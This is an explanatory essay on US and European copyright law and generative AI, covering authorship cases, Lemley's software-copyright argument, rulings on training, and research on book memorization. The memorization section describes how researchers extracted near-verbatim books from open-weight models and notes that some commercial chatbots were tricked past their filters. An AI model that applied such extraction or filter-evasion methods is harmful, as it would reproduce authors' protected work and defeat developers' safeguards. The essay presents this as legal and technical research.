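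Stephen Thaler tested the simplest case by applying to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" named as the author. He admitted that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright*. He lost in the district court in 2023 and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 2025. The appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, because its provisions measure the length of protection by the author's life and pass certain rights to a widow, widower or children, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling rules out Abbott and Rothman's proposal unless Congress changes the law, but Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* points out that it leaves open how much a human must contribute.

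Allen's lawsuit raises that question. He sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024 and asked for judgment in August 2025, with a supporting brief from Lee. According to FKKS's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, his main argument is that the Office holds AI users to a stricter standard than photographers, who get copyright even when chance affects the picture. The Office replies that photographers own only what reflects their own decisions, such as pose and lighting. In *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, McBrayer expected a ruling by the third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 7 July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

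Even a clear ruling would be an imperfect test of prompt-based copyright. Allen kept his prompts secret, so the Office could not decide whether they contained creative details that appeared in the picture. He also had to accept or reject each image as a whole in his version of Midjourney. The Office says the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users revise an image step by step in plain English. Someone who directs dozens of such revisions has a better claim to have controlled the image than Allen did.

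Courts are further from testing Lemley's account of how to prove copying, because a test needs a plaintiff who owns a copyright in AI output. In recent cases, artists have sued over their own work. In one, described in Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For*, the defendant argued that AI could have made the same work as the plaintiff, Vedros. The court rejected this argument and found infringement. The ruling is consistent with Lemley's account, which concerns actual independent creation and works whose expression came from a machine. In another case, a New York judge dismissed an artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers from his art. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the artist had not shown substantial similarity, so the ordinary test still applies when the work allegedly copied was made by a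 human.

### "The End of Software Copyright"

Lemley has since applied the authorship argument to computer programs, where far more money depends on it. His paper *The End of Software Copyright* appeared on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, and Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026) reprinted the abstract in December. Lemley cites surveys suggesting that nearly 90% of programmers use AI tools such as Claude Code or Codex to write software. He argues that nobody can hold copyright in the resulting code, however the tool produced it:

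1. The tool may reproduce somebody's proprietary code. The user then loses protection even for original code intermingled with it.
2. The tool may reproduce open source code, which its owners let others use on certain terms. Most such licences are "viral", in Lemley's word, so a user who incorporates the code, even unknowingly, has agreed to let others copy the user's own code.
3. The tool may write new code, which has no human author.

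The argument about proprietary code depends on how much of a program the copying affects. The Copyright Act denies protection to any part of a work that uses existing material unlawfully, so a copied function in one file does not necessarily remove protection from the rest of the program. The copying must also be unlawful for this rule to apply. Short or purely functional passages may have no protection, and the Supreme Court held that Google's much larger copying from Java was fair use.

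Open source code is a weaker example, because a duty to share code is different from having no copyright in it. Open source licences work through copyright, since the owner permits copying only on certain terms. Many programmers use permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, which require little more than keeping a notice. It is also doubtful that people can agree to a licence without knowing it applies to them. A court might instead treat them as infringers and order them to pay damages or remove the code.

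Both arguments also matter less if the tools rarely reproduce existing code. According to Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, the Ninth Circuit has held that the coding assistant Copilot creates new code rather than stripped copies. If that is generally true, Lemley's conclusion depends mainly on his claim that new AI code has no author.

That claim is the strongest of the three for a program that somebody requested in a sentence and never edited. It is weaker for ordinary commercial software, where programmers may design the structure, rewrite passages and combine the tool's output with their own code. The Office would protect those contributions if they were creative enough. Copyright might then cover only parts of a program, which would be a serious problem for its owner but would not end software copyright.

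Other scholars had already reached parts of Lemley's conclusion. Asay, in *Artificial Code*, argues that much AI-generated software is ineligible for copyright and that this threatens the legal basis of open source. A project cannot use copyright to enforce its terms on code that nobody owns. Sonali Maitra, also at Stanford, thinks a dominant share of new code already has no copyright and that those lines are very hard to identify. She wants Congress to withdraw copyright from programs altogether, with a temporary arrangement for existing ones, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Maitra on Code Without Copyright* (2026). Lee, in *Vibe Coding Authorship*, blames the Copyright Office for what he calls "copyright contraction" and proposes a different test for the courts. His essay is the most direct challenge to Lemley's claim about new code, although it is not a reply to the paper.

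Lemley does not expect the software industry to collapse. He thinks it may muddle through or persuade Congress to change the law, much as he predicted in 2024 that owners would seek new rights. Bloomberg Law's *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (2026) had already raised the possibility of a new form of intellectual property for AI-generated code. Companies are documenting what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. But in the Bloomberg Law article, as reproduced on the law firm McKool Smith's website, the lawyer Paul Keller warns that an expert witness could prompt a chatbot to produce nearly identical code, casting doubt on whether the original was ever a secret.

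## 2025 to 2026: Court rulings on training, and text that models can reproduce

Courts have barely addressed Lemley's ideas about AI output, but in 2025 they began to rule on training. That June, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other that training a language model on books was fair use. Lemley had represented the defendants in both cases. In September 2026, an appeals court rejected the fair use defense of a company that had trained a legal search engine.

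### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because the purpose was to build a system that writes new text. The authors who sued did not claim that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but he rejected that defense for the pirated copies Anthropic kept in a permanent library, even if it later used some of them for training.

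Alsup's result fits "Fair Learning" better than his reasoning does. Lemley and Casey's presumption covers copying to learn the unprotected parts of a work, but Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen books partly for the quality of their writing, and he counted this against the company under the second fair use factor. He still held that the training was fair use because he thought its purpose was very different from the books' purpose. His treatment of the pirated copies is closer to the article's footnote on paying for access.

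Alsup let the piracy claims proceed as a class action, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, four times the ordinary statutory minimum of $750. The payment covers past conduct and does not license future training. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's reasoning on fair use.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

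Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey. He also found training highly transformative, but, as Lemley and Cooper note, he stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. He wrote that his decision established only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta had acted lawfully.

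Chhabria thought the plaintiffs should have argued market dilution, the theory that AI output harms a work's market by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copies it. He suggested this might happen to ordinary romance or spy novels. The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a similar view a month earlier.

Chhabria and Alsup disagreed openly about the comparison with human learning. Alsup had written that the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because teaching children does not create a product that lets one person generate countless competing books with very little time or creativity.

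Chhabria is right about the difference in scale, but it may not be legally relevant. Lemley and Cooper say that market dilution "is not the law". They cite a 2000 decision in which the Ninth Circuit excused a company that had copied Sony's software to make a program for playing PlayStation games on a computer. The court called the program a legitimate competitor and held that some loss to Sony did not rule out fair use. The decision is good authority that competition alone does not defeat the defence, but weaker authority on scale, since Sony faced one rival product rather than an unlimited supply. "Fair Learning" itself had taken seriously the possibility that lesser-known musicians would lose sales to a song generator.

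Chhabria also directly addressed two of the article's ideas. He agreed that authors cannot count the loss of fees for AI training as market harm, because that reasoning is circular. But he rejected Meta's argument that it had copied the books only for statistical information about language. He reasoned that word order, word choice and syntax are how people express their ideas. If other judges agree, language model developers will have trouble using the fair learning presumption and will have to rely, as Meta successfully did, on the wider claim that a model has a new purpose.

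### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The third case concerned a much simpler system. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in judicial opinions. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from opinions. It already had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it needed examples of good answers to train the system.

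A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In February 2025 a trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair.

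The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed that decision on 29 September 2026. When Lemley and Cooper wrote their paper earlier that year, only trial courts had ruled on whether AI training is fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw.

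Ross has a reasonable claim to the fair learning presumption. The law is in the public domain, and the search engine showed users only passages from opinions, never the headnotes. It learned which passages answer which questions, and that looks more like a function than anybody's expression. But Ross already had the opinions, so it did not need the headnotes to reach the law. Thomson Reuters made this point on appeal, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. The headnotes spared Ross the work of identifying each point of law, putting it into words and finding a supporting passage. Some of that work is creative selection, which "Fair Learning" accepts that a compiler can own.

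The fourth factor is a bigger problem for Ross, because direct interference with a work's core market outweighs the presumption. Ross advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. Accolade also competed with Sega, whose code it had studied, but a customer who bought an Accolade game could still buy Sega's games. A law firm that subscribes to one research service has much less reason to pay for another. The Third Circuit's result is therefore compatible with "Fair Learning", even though an AI developer lost.

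Part of the trial judge's reasoning conflicts with it. As the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained, Bibas thought harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its own data to train AI. Lemley has criticised this circular argument about lost licensing fees since 2007.

Two advocacy groups read the appellate decision in opposite ways. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan took the decision as a warning to the makers of chatbots and image generators. The Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had done "a disservice to fair use" and had misapplied merger, the rule that denies protection when an idea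 can be put in only a few ways. The merger objection has some force, since Westlaw's editors generally follow a court's own language and there are few short, accurate ways to state a legal rule.

Madigan's warning is harder to assess. Ross's system was not generative, and few chatbots exist to replace one particular source. A developer that trains on millions of books can argue that it does not compete directly with any of them. But a tool that outputs no one else's expression used to look like the easy case for fair use. After *Ross*, a developer cannot assume that such a tool qualifies if it takes customers from the company whose work the developer copied. A service that answers questions from a newspaper's articles is at greater legal risk than a general-purpose model.

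The decision may not be final. Ross asked for an extension until 3 November to seek a rehearing by the full court, and met no opposition, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

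### How much text do models memorize?

None of these three rulings was about a system that gave users copies of the plaintiffs' work. Other plaintiffs do make that complaint, and a New York judge has let the *New York Times* pursue it against Microsoft and OpenAI. Lemley wrote in 2024 that he expected such output to be rare, although "Foundation Models and Fair Use", which he co-wrote in 2023, had reported experiments in which popular models generated text very similar to copyrighted works. That paper warned that fair use might not cover such output and recommended technical safeguards against it.

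That paper showed that copying could happen, but a copyright case usually concerns a particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several developers had used for training.

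At each step in generating text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 by multiplying the probabilities of those 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. At 99% a token it is about 60%, and at 50% a token it is less than one in a quadrillion. The researchers repeated the test every ten characters until they reached the end of the book.

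They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. Chance does not produce probabilities that high. When they tested Meta's Llama models on books published after training had ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of those books, the most likely ordinary passage had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

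Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows the share of each of two books that is in passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% or more | The same, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | The same, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
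| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The training data of all three models included Books3, so a model does not necessarily memorize a book it was trained on. Size and popularity partly explain the differences, since larger models generally memorize more, as do models trained on the same text many times. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%.

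The researchers also tried to recover a whole book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a method that always picks the most likely continuation it can find. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they added the next chapter heading and let it continue. It produced nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 99.2%. Most of the differences were in formatting or in British versus American spelling.

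Averages had hidden this, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3 but practically all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria had relied on evidence that Llama could not produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. The results for Kadrey's own *Sandman Slim* fit that evidence. But with longer prompts, Cooper and colleagues could extract most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. They extracted it in 50-token pieces, prompting the model each time with the real text that came before, so the finding does not strictly contradict the evidence in court. It does suggest that the model contained more of the book than that evidence indicated.

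Lemley's word "rare" is therefore accurate for the average book but not for some famous ones. It may still be accurate for ordinary use, because the researchers in these experiments were deliberately trying to extract text, and little is known about how often models repeat their training text unprompted. Commercial chatbots also have filters. Lemley and Cooper report that other researchers nevertheless extracted long, nearly exact passages of books from four commercial systems. Those researchers had to trick Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.1 into producing the text, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3.

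### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model contains a copy of a book, its developer may have infringed even if nobody asks the model for the text. US courts have rejected the claim that a model is an adaptation of everything it was trained on, but they have not decided whether it contains copies of what it memorized. Cooper and James Grimmelmann argued in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025) that it does contain them. They reasoned that if a model can recite long stretches of a book, that text must be encoded in its weights, because it could not have come from anywhere else.

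Lemley and Cooper accept this technical description but draw a narrower legal conclusion. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it. Llama 3.1 70B is probably a copy of *Harry Potter* under that definition, because a short prompt yields the same text every time, but probably not of *Sandman Slim*, since thousands of attempts produce nothing like the book.

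The hard cases are books that a model reproduces only once in many attempts. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to a huge tree of possible continuations, only one of which is the book. It would be odd to say that the model stores all the others, since there are more of them than atoms in the observable universe. A word processor can produce *Hamlet* too, but only if somebody types the play into it. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a court would find that the model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract.

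They also give the best reason to doubt where this line falls. The continuation that matches the book may be thousands of times likelier than any other single continuation, and a better search method can sometimes find it on the first try. Whether a model contains a copy would then depend on the state of extraction research. A developer could release a model that seemed lawful and, without changing it, learn a year later that it contained many copies.

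Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA won a ruling that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. That ruling is under appeal. In London, the High Court rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an infringing copy. The court reasoned that the model's weights did not store the pictures. The cases involved different laws, media and evidence, so the rulings conflict less than they appear to. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, both results could be right if the lyrics were easy to extract and the pictures were not.

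Adi Haviv, Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that extracting a work from a model does not prove that the model contains it, because the text appears only with the help of prompts and prior knowledge. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that a brain scan needs a separate system to draw the picture, while a language model generates the text itself. The *Harry Potter* experiment supports Lemley and Cooper, since a prompt of a few tokens cannot have supplied a 304-page book. Haviv and colleagues also say that models mostly memorize generic or weakly protected material, which is hard to reconcile with the novels in the extraction study.

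On policy the two sides are much closer. Lemley and Cooper call the result of their own test unsatisfying. It would treat companies that publish their models more harshly than those that keep them private, because every download would make another copy of each memorized book. Cooper and colleagues' conservative guess is that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded a million times. A court can also order infringing copies destroyed, and nobody knows how to remove one book from a model cleanly. A developer might still escape liability by showing fair use, or by persuading a court that a copy nobody can practically reach is too trivial to count.

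Lemley and Cooper would prefer infringement to depend only on a model's output. Courts could reach that result by extending decisions that ignore the brief copies a computer makes while streaming a film, though a model's weights last much longer than those copies. Congress could instead delete the word "reproduced" from the definition of "fixed", so that copyright covered only copies that people can perceive or that communicate the work to them, but Lemley and Cooper fear that lobbyists would make the Act worse if Congress reopened it. The amendment also might not be enough, because the statute includes works that people can perceive "with the aid of a machine", and anyone with the right hardware can extract *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B.
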